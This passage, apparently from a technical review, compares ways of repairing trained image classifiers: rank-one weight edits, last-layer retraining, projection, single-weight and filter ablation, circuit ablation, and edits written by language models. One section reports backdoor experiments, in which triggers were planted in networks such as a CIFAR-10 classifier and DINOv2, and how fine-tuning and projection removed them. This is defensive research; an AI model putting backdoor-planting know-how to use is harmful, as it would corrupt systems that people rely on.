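To measure what the network relied on, researchers used Dominoes images, which have a spurious digit above an object that determines the class. They swapped the object for one from another image and recorded how much the output changed, then did the same with the digit. In the standard network, the object accounted for 69.9% of the combined change. This share rose to 81.6% after retraining the classification layer, and to 85.7% after retraining the last convolution as well. With the attention module, it was 95.2%.

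Accuracy improved less. The figures below are for images in which the cue points to the wrong class. Both repairs used 1,000 balanced images, plus 1,000 more to choose the settings.

| Dataset | Standard network (%) | New classification layer (%) | With attention module (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious | 89.2 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
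| Spuco-Animals | 39.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

These networks were ResNet-18s without pretraining. On Waterbirds, the new classification layer improved accuracy by 5.9 points and the attention module by 7.2, close to the dynamic edit's gain of 6.28. The networks, training sets and accuracy measures all differ, so this does not show that the methods are equally good. But if Yang and colleagues did not pretrain their network either, the edit's modest result on Waterbirds seems less disappointing.

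A rank-one edit to a convolutional layer also acts before pooling, while the cue and the object still occupy different locations. It can change the layer's response to the forest without changing its response to the bird, provided that their keys differ. This advantage disappears if the cue covers the object. On coloured digits, where the spurious cue is the digit's own colour, the attention module did no better than a new classification layer. An edit would face a similar problem because the keys would contain both shape and colour.

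### Fine-tuning against backdoors

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor almost completely when there is enough clean data, but the result depends on the set-up. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 networks with the kind of trigger that Gu and colleagues introduced. In the standard set-up of BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defences, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 5% or less in all 11 runs, averaging about 1.5%. In their own set-up, with 2,500 clean images (5% of the training set), it succeeded in only one of eight runs and left an average attack success rate of 37%. The two set-ups differed in the network and the share of poisoned images, among other things. A developer therefore cannot assume that 2,500 clean images are enough.

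Newer methods change what fine-tuning optimises. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), FT-SAM favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, to suppress parameters that are sensitive to the backdoor. SAU creates adversarial changes to images and trains the network to stop responding to the features these changes share with the trigger.

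Some of these methods tolerate smaller datasets. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies networks that locate and name objects. When the clean data shrank from 5% to 1.25% of the dataset, the median attack success rate rose from 16.3% to 26.9% on the VOC dataset and from 3.7% to 10.8% on MTSD, a traffic-sign dataset. Even with 1.25%, the method gave better results than the strongest competing defence did with 5%. But 1.25% of a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 is still 625 images, far more than Yang and colleagues used.

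Xu and colleagues also question the usual measure of a defence's harm, which is the drop in the backdoored network's accuracy. They argue that researchers should apply the same defence to a twin as well, a network trained in the same way but without a working backdoor. In the standard set-up, fine-tuning lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 2.10 percentage points and the twin's by only 0.13. Fine-pruning, which removes little-used neurons and then fine-tunes, lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data but by 0.28 points with all of it. Part of the drop therefore comes from having little clean data, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

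The starting point can also distort the figure. For three of the attacks in BackdoorBench, the training settings never reduced the step size, which left the networks less accurate than they should have been. Fine-tuning largely completed their training, so it seemed to raise accuracy while removing the backdoor. Yang and colleagues reduced the step size twice during training, so their figures do not have this fault. They did not test a twin, which would show how much accuracy a network with nothing to correct loses when edited.

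### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

A repair can preserve accuracy on the ordinary test set and still make a network less accurate on blurred or noisy images. Every method Brown and colleagues tried had this effect, though the more constrained ones generally did less damage.

Images from the editing task were corrupted in 19 ways, each at five strengths. In both VGG16 and a vision transformer, the edit of Santurkar and colleagues lost less accuracy than training several layers to match the same kind of activations. Using labels to fine-tune the edited layer and those after it lost more than either. As noted earlier, this measure exaggerates the damage, but the order of the methods is still informative because they all faced the same corruptions. However, a method that is less accurate on the uncorrupted images also has less accuracy to lose.

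The rank restriction explains only part of the advantage, because direct low-rank editing, which doesn't use $C$, lost more accuracy than the other methods in this test. In a convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels, its rank-one version learns only 1,024 numbers and applies them identically at every location. A developer who uses this method can skip computing $C$, but the edit may be less reliable under unfamiliar conditions.

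Brown and colleagues also propose one-layer interpolation, a compromise between editing and fine-tuning. It fine-tunes a single layer on labelled examples and then mixes the old and new weights:

$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,W + \alpha\,W'.$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to balance the new task against the old one. If the layer is the classification layer and $W'$ minimises the usual loss on the new examples, that loss never rises as $\alpha$ increases, because it is a convex function of the layer's weights. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy behaved similarly when they changed other layers, for which there is no such proof.

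One-layer interpolation was tested on a large CLIP network with three tasks the network did poorly on: recognizing handwritten digits, recognizing house numbers and estimating the distance to a vehicle. Fine-tuning the whole network gave a better balance between the new task and ImageNet for digits and house numbers, but changing one of the later layers could be better for distances. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, one-layer interpolation preserved more accuracy than full fine-tuning for some layers in all three tasks, though for digits and house numbers this happened only when $\alpha$ was close to 1. Other layers did worse than full fine-tuning, so restricting a change to one layer does not guarantee robustness.

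The editing and test data overlapped slightly in these experiments. The edits on repainted pictures used images from the ImageNet validation set, and the corrupted test set contains altered versions of the same images. The overlap averaged about 0.2% of the set, too little to explain much of the results. More importantly, Yang and colleagues measured overall accuracy only on ordinary test images, so we don't know how rectification affects accuracy on blurred or noisy ones.

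### Several faults in one network

A network may rely on more than one cue, and repeated edits can interfere with each other. Suppose a developer corrects the key $k_1$ and then makes a separate edit for $k_2$. The second edit changes the output for $k_1$ by

$$\frac{k_2^\top C^{-1} k_1}{k_2^\top C^{-1} k_2}\,(v_2 - W_1 k_2),$$

where $W_1$ is the matrix after the first edit. If the whitened keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the first key receives 60% of the second correction and no longer maps to its target.

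The developer can avoid this by solving for both keys together. With the keys as the columns of $K_*$ and their corrections as the columns of $R$, the smallest change that satisfies both constraints is

$$\Delta W = R\,(K_*^\top C^{-1} K_*)^{-1} K_*^\top C^{-1},$$

which generally has rank two. If the two whitened keys point in almost the same direction but need different corrections, the inverse in this formula becomes very large. The change to the weights grows with it, and so do the side effects. A joint solution is also possible only if the developer still has the earlier pair or has saved its key and value.

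In the fossil experiments of Panigrahi and colleagues, a sequence of edits usually performed about as well as the last edit alone. But Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) report in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that many successive edits can make a language model lose what it had learned, first slowly and then abruptly. A classifier with three or four known faults needs far fewer edits, so it may never reach that point. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing the layer separately for each edit is promising, but their experiments repaired only one fault per network.

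Retraining can deal with several cues at once if the new dataset is balanced for all of them. On UrbanCars, which has misleading backgrounds and misleading objects beside the cars, a new classification layer raised accuracy by 14.1 points. The drawback is that two classes and three cues, each present or absent, already make 16 combinations to find and label.

### Choosing between them

An edit is most attractive when the cue is a fixed mark, such as a logo or text, that the developer can cleanly add to or remove from an image. It also suits cases where the affected classes are unknown or labels are expensive, because one pair of images can correct the response to the mark in many classes. The developer should still have a varied sample of ordinary images for $C$ and a way to check what else changed.

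Last-layer retraining is the better choice when the cue varies a lot, as a background does, and a few hundred balanced and labelled images are available, especially if the network was pretrained on a large dataset. The attention module is worth trying when the cue and the object are in different parts of the image and about 1,000 balanced images are available. If the owner suspects a backdoor but has never seen the trigger, they have no pair to edit with, so fine-tuning on as much clean data as possible is more practical.

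A developer who has both a matched pair and a few hundred labelled images has little reason to choose between the repairs in advance, because an edit takes about a minute and logistic regression on saved features is similarly quick. The developer can try both and compare them on labelled images set aside before training.

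## How does it compare with other repairs of a finished model?

Fine-tuning and last-layer retraining correct a network by training it on new examples. Other repairs leave nearly all the trained weights unchanged and change one part of the computation, such as a direction in the activations, a single connection or a few filters. Several of these are also rank-one changes that use different vectors, so the algebra of the rank-one edit helps explain where they work.

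### Projecting the cue out of the activations

Anders and colleagues introduced two versions of Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) in 2022. Both first find a direction $u$ in a layer's activations that separates images with the cue from images without it. The user supplies images of each kind, which need not be matched pairs.

The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a fixed step before the next layer. If $u$ has length one and $c$ is the average component along $u$ for clean images, the step replaces an activation $h$ with

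$$h' = h - u\,(u^\top h) + c\,u.$$

The next layer then computes

$$Wh' + b = \big(W - (Wu)\,u^\top\big)\,h + (b + c\,Wu).$$

Inserting the step is therefore the same as making a rank-one change to $W$ and adjusting the offset $b$. (In a convolution that pads the image with zeros, the new offset is slightly wrong at the border.)

A rectifying edit has a similar form. Let $k_c$ be the key of the cleansed image and $t = k^* - k_c$ what the cue adds to it. Without the non-linear steps, the target is $v^* = Wk_c$, so the correction is $-Wt$ and

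$$W' = W\left(I - \frac{t\,d^\top}{d^\top k^*}\right), \qquad d = C^{-1}k^*.$$

The projection uses one direction both to detect the cue and to remove it. The edit detects the cue with $d$, which accounts for the key statistics, and removes $t$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the second channel responds only to the trigger, both methods produce the matrix that deletes this channel.

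However, a projection resets one component to its clean average and keeps the rest of the activation, while an edit targets the layer's whole response to one particular cleansed image. Suppose a logo hides half of the object, so that the key is $(0.5, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Projecting out the second channel gives $(0.5, 0)$. The edit gives $(1, 0)$, which restores the hidden half. But it also adds half an object to an image in which the logo hides nothing, turning $(1, 1)$ into $(1.5, 0)$.

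The projection does more harm if $u$ contains part of the object. Suppose the cue appears only in images of one class, whose key without the cue is $(1, 0)$, and the other classes have the key $(0, 0)$. If $u$ is the direction from the other classes to the images with the cue, $(1, 1)$, projecting it out turns the clean key into $(0.5, -0.5)$, before the constant is added back. This may be why P-ClArC ruined accuracy on the affected class in Yang and colleagues' test with a spurious logo but did much less damage in their backdoor test, where the poisoned images came from many classes.

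The augmentative version, A-ClArC, instead adds the cue's direction to the activations of images from every class and then trains later layers on the result. Because the cue is now present in every class, it no longer helps predict the label, and the network can learn to ignore it. This requires labelled images and further training, so A-ClArC is closer to fine-tuning than to an edit.

*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) folds a projection into a layer's weights. The projection can remove several directions, so the edit can have a rank above one. Yao planted a trigger in DINOv2-Base, a vision transformer, and used 64 unlabelled image pairs to find the directions to remove. The edit reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, while fine-pruning left it at 100%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 98.4% after the edit.

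Projection also depends on choosing a suitable layer. In a separate comparison of DINOv2's 12 layers, projecting at the layer that best separated triggered from clean images left an attack success rate of 82.2%. Projecting at layers 7 to 10 lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 to 11.3 points. Yao derives an upper bound on the expected harm to clean images, which is zero if their activations do not vary along the removed directions. Over 84 projections, a risk score based on the bound correlated at about 0.5 with the actual increase in loss, so it is useful as a warning but does not predict the increase precisely.

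### Replacing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change only one weight in the last layer for each class they correct. They treat the cue as a "fictitious class" that the network could have been trained to recognise. For Waterbirds, the method works like this:

1. Copy the network and give the copy a new last layer that classifies the background instead of the bird.
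2. Train only this layer, on images labelled "water" or "land".
3. Score each of its connections by how much it contributes to recognising the background.
4. Find the connection with the highest score and replace the corresponding weight in the original network.

The score of a connection for class $c$ is

$$\frac{H(G)}{H(A)} \cdot G^c \cdot A^c,$$

where $A^c$ is the sum of its activations over the images of class $c$, $G^c$ is the sum of the sizes of its loss gradients, and $H$ is the entropy of each quantity over the classes. The score favours a connection that is active mainly for a few classes but whose weight affects the decisions about many.

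If $w$ is the vector of weights for one class and $w_j$ is the chosen weight, the replacement is

$$w_j' = -\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}.$$

This makes the plane that represents the class score perpendicular to its original position. For $w = (0.5, 1)$, the first weight changes from 0.5 to −4.

The replacement value makes the feature count strongly against the class. Hakemi and colleagues describe the change as cancelling the weight's ability to discriminate, but setting the weight to zero would be enough to do that. In their test on CIFAR-10, one such change lowered accuracy on a chosen class to almost zero without harming the other classes, as we would expect if the feature now greatly lowers the class score when active.

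A full replacement is usually too strong for a spurious cue, and Hakemi and colleagues argue that spuriousness is a matter of degree anyway. A sea background is legitimate evidence for a seagull if the classifier will mostly see seagulls at sea. They therefore mix the old and new weights, with a neutralisation rate $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$r\,w_j' + (1-r)\,w_j = w_j\left(1 - \frac{r}{r_0}\right), \qquad r_0 = \frac{w_j^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + 1}.$$

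The right-hand side, which follows from their formula, shows that the weight reaches zero at $r = r_0$ and changes sign beyond it. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights per class, so $r_0$ is likely to be small. The best rates were about 13% on Waterbirds and 65% on CelebA. If $r_0$ were 1%, a rate of 13% would multiply the weight by −12. These repairs therefore probably worked by using one feature to offset evidence about the cue from many others.

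A developer can also apply a fraction of a rank-one edit. Changing a single weight is itself a rank-one edit, in which each of the two vectors has one non-zero entry. In the final layer, this changes how one feature affects one class score, whereas an edit to an earlier layer can affect every class.

The benchmark results are strong. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s, and the figures are worst-group accuracies.

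| Method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MetaShift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.3 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Single-weight edit | 93.2 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |

The single-weight edit did about as well as last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, worse on CelebA, and better on MetaShift, a test with cats and dogs photographed in surroundings that differ from those in training. The gender cue in CelebA may be harder to isolate, since maps of the network's features showed it less clearly separated than the cues in the other two datasets.

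The method needs far more data than its name suggests. To train the copied layer, Hakemi and colleagues used 16,788 images labelled by background for Waterbirds and 202,599 labelled by gender for CelebA. These images don't need the original class labels and can come from outside the original training set. Hakemi and colleagues list the method as needing no group labels, but they choose $r$ by checking whether the worst group has improved or another group has become the worst, which requires some images labelled by group.

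It also fails when a cue has no feature of its own. Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones, then tried to make it forget each digit separately. This worked for every digit except 3, apparently because a 3 shares its features with an 8. A rank-one edit has the same problem when the cue's key is a sum of ordinary keys.

### Switching off filters

An older approach removes whole components. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces COAR-Edit, which estimates how much each component contributes to a prediction and then sets the harmful ones to zero. In a convolutional network, the components are the filters, and a ResNet-50 has 22,720 of them.

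To estimate the contributions, they switch off random subsets of the filters and record how the network's output for an image changes. The output is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They then fit a linear model,

$$f(z; C') \approx b^{(z)} + \sum_{c_i \notin C'} w_i^{(z)},$$

where $z$ is the image, $C'$ is the set of filters switched off and $w_i^{(z)}$ is the contribution of filter $c_i$. A statistical test identifies filters that do more harm on the images to be corrected than on a set of reference images. The user supplies a few labelled images of both kinds and chooses how many filters to remove.

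Using only 20 training images from each of the four groups, Shah and colleagues switched off 210 filters in a Waterbirds classifier. This raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. On CelebA, switching off 26 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85% but lowered overall accuracy by 5%.

To test a backdoor, they put a blue square on half of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and left the labels correct. The square was then a spurious cue in training that an attacker could use later. Adding it to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, they found 25 filters whose removal restored accuracy to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 1%. Accuracy here is the share of images classified correctly, not the attack success rate.

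Switching off a filter deletes one row of a weight matrix, which is also a rank-one change. This removes all of the filter's responses, including those to ordinary images, whereas a rectifying edit can keep the filter and change only its response to one input direction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ablation is unlikely to be the most effective way to edit a network, and present COAR-Edit as a test of their attributions.

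COAR's attributions take a lot of computation. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they required testing 100,000 random subsets of filters. But measures that need less computation were much worse at predicting the effect of removing filters. With 5% of the filters switched off, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for the best alternative, which removes one filter at a time. Neuron conductance, the measure that would correct the attribution formula in Yang and colleagues' layer score, had a low correlation. The comparison tested predictions about removing filters, not about which layer to choose for a rank-one edit, but it is another reason to check an attribution score against real interventions.

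### Ablating features in a transformer's circuits

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each as a vector called a token. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and small networks called MLPs, which process each token separately. A single neuron in these models often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off may remove more than the cue.

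Researchers therefore train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. They then trace which features influence one another from layer to layer, and call the resulting graph a circuit. To ablate a feature, they set its strength $z(h)$ to a typical value $\bar z$:

$$h' = h - \big(z(h) - \bar z\big)\,a,$$

where $a$ is the vector that the feature adds to the activation $h$. If $z(h)$ were a linear function of $h$, this would be a rank-one change plus a constant. But a feature's strength is exactly zero in most inputs, so if the typical value is also zero, the ablation does nothing unless the feature is active. A rank-one weight edit cannot have a threshold of this kind.

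*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied the idea to seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, such as graffiti for freight cars. For each class, a person inspected the circuit of one image and picked out the spurious feature. The researchers then measured how well the class score separated pictures of the real object from pictures of the cue alone. Ablating the chosen feature raised the average AUC from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a class, reached an average AUC of 0.917.

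Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, automated the selection of features to remove. They worked with CLIP-ViT-B/32, a transformer version of CLIP, and trained a linear classifier on its output to recognise the birds in Waterbirds. They traced one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. Features in both circuits should describe the birds, so Chen, Li and Peng ablated the features that appeared in only one. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%. SpLiCE, a method that removes concepts from the last layer by hand, reached 60%. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95% with the automated method.

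Chen and colleagues report accuracy for only two of the four groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on land. An intervention that made the network favour "waterbird" in general would also improve accuracy on waterbirds on land, and would most clearly reduce it on landbirds on water. When they ablated random features instead, accuracy fell to 22% on waterbirds on land and rose to 100% on landbirds on land, so ablation can shift this network's predictions toward one class in general. Without results for the other two groups, we cannot tell how much of the 23-point gain came from removing background features.

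Both methods change the network's activations as it runs and leave its weights unchanged. The user also needs the second model, which takes a large set of images to train but can then be used for many cues.

### Edits written by language models

In 2026, researchers began to let language models edit other networks directly. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) gave five language models tools to read a classifier's weights, test it and change it. Each request came with five or eight example images, labelled with the desired answers, and 64 reference images whose predictions should stay the same. The language models could not see the images or use gradients.

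Their Waterbirds task did not involve removing the reliance on backgrounds. The editor had to move one species to the other class, for instance so that the network would call a particular waterbird a landbird. The net score is the share of test images of that species that moved, minus the share of other images whose predictions changed. On networks with standard training, Waterbirds was the hardest dataset:

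| Network | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18, trained for editing | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ViT-B/16, standard training | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/16, trained for editing | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The networks trained for editing had undergone similar edits during training. The standard networks' low scores are understandable, since a network that only has to tell waterbirds from landbirds doesn't need to represent each species separately. The task also includes no cleansed image whose activations the editor could copy.

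Claude Opus nearly always arrived at a rank-one edit without being told to make one. Its changes to the last layer had approximately the form

$$W' = W + \beta\,(e_t - e_y)\,d^\top,$$

where $d$ points from the average features of the reference images to those of the example images. The vector $e_t - e_y$ raises the score of the new class $t$ and lowers that of the old class $y$ by the same amount. The edit resembles Santurkar and colleagues' but uses no key statistics and aims at a label instead of an activation. It also changed few weights, usually those for 2% to 8% of the features.

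The first of these edits typically lowered accuracy on the full test set by 5 to 10 points. Later edits recovered much of that loss, but final accuracy was still 3 to 4 points below the original. Weaker language models did worse, with Gemma-4-26B averaging 0.30 over all the tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash 0.45, against 0.68 for Opus.

Yao questions whether such repairs need a language model. Two open Qwen models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, tried to repair networks with damaged weights, such as flipped bits. Each model repaired three of five damaged DINOv2 networks. A fixed procedure that finds and clips abnormally large weights repaired all five in under a second each, while the larger Qwen model took about two minutes.

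The larger model did no better when it only had to choose from a set of ready-made repairs, picking the right one in 6 of 18 cases against 15 for the fixed procedure. Both failed on the backdoor, where the fixed procedure made no change. Accuracy was 42.5% for both, although an exhaustive search found a repair that reached 65.0%. Yao notes that stronger closed models may still be useful for open-ended diagnosis. But the fixed procedure was faster and more reliable than these two models at repairing damaged weights, and neither approach removed the need for a person who already knew about the backdoor's trigger.

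### Comparing results on Waterbirds

Most of these papers use the Waterbirds benchmark, but they differ in the network, its starting accuracy and the information the repair receives.

| Repair | Network | Worst group before (%) | After (%) | Images that define the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic rank-one edit | ResNet-34 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 10 cleansed images |
| COAR-Edit | ResNet-50 | 64 | 83 | 80, labelled by group |
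| Single-weight edit | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 93.2 | 16,788, labelled by background |
| Single-weight edit | ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 93.6 | Images labelled by background |
| Circuit ablation | CLIP-ViT-B/32 | 48 | 71 (waterbirds on land only) | Training images with each background |

The closest comparison is between COAR-Edit and the dynamic rank-one edit of Yang and colleagues. Both networks started with an overall accuracy of about 87% and a worst-group accuracy in the low sixties. COAR-Edit raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points, compared with about 6 for the rank-one edit. But COAR-Edit used eight times as many images, along with their group labels, and its larger network may contain better features of the birds. The result still suggests that changing many components helps when a cue is as varied as a background.

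The single-weight edit and last-layer retraining are easier to compare, since both used a ResNet-50 and the standard Waterbirds groups. Their scores are practically equal. Last-layer retraining needs far fewer images, though each must also have a bird label.

Yang and colleagues compare rectification with ClArC on the same networks, using logos and skin patches as the cues. None of the other repairs in this table has a comparable result against rectification, so the table gives no basis for ranking them.

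### Rank-one edits on vision transformers

The algebra carries over easily to transformers. Each linear layer in an MLP multiplies every token by the same matrix, so the token is the key and no filters need rearranging. Meng and colleagues' rank-one edits to language models change this kind of layer.

Researchers have also tested rank-one edits on vision transformers. Brown and colleagues included a vision transformer in their replication. Ropinski and Kranz found that Claude's last-layer edits were almost exactly rank one on both ViT-B/16 and ResNets. Hakemi and colleagues corrected the same kind of transformer by changing single weights, but their Waterbirds transformer already had a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, so there was much less to repair than in the ResNet-50.

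COAR-Edit, which is not a rank-one method overall, made CLIP ViT-B/16 less easily misled by words written in an image. Shah and colleagues used images with artificially added text to choose which components to edit. The edit raised accuracy on photographs with real text from 54% to 86%. The photographs included several words, such as "taxi" and "EU", so this is broader evidence than Santurkar and colleagues' iPod test.

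There is less evidence for rectification itself. Yang and colleagues tested their choice of layer on ResNets and EfficientNets, both convolutional networks. The closest equivalent on a transformer is Yao's backdoor repair of DINOv2. It also used image pairs and a low-rank weight change, but it projected out the trigger instead of aiming for the activations of a cleansed image.

Attention could make the edit harder. A logo covers only a few patches, but attention can copy its signal to other tokens, and the skip connections around every block carry the copies to later layers. An edit to one MLP layer has to counteract the signal in whatever form it reaches that layer. In a language model that had learned to continue repeated sequences, Yao found that a projection in one layer reduced the behaviour only from 100% to 91.7%, because several attention heads supported the behaviour.

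However, attention can combine information for a later layer that a convolutional network does not bring together. Yao tested this with images whose class depended on a combination of three distant patches. Changing only the last layer of a small vision transformer solved the task completely, but a ResNet-18 stayed at chance until Yao trained all its weights. A rank-one edit to one linear layer has the same limit, because the layer can only recombine the features that reach it.
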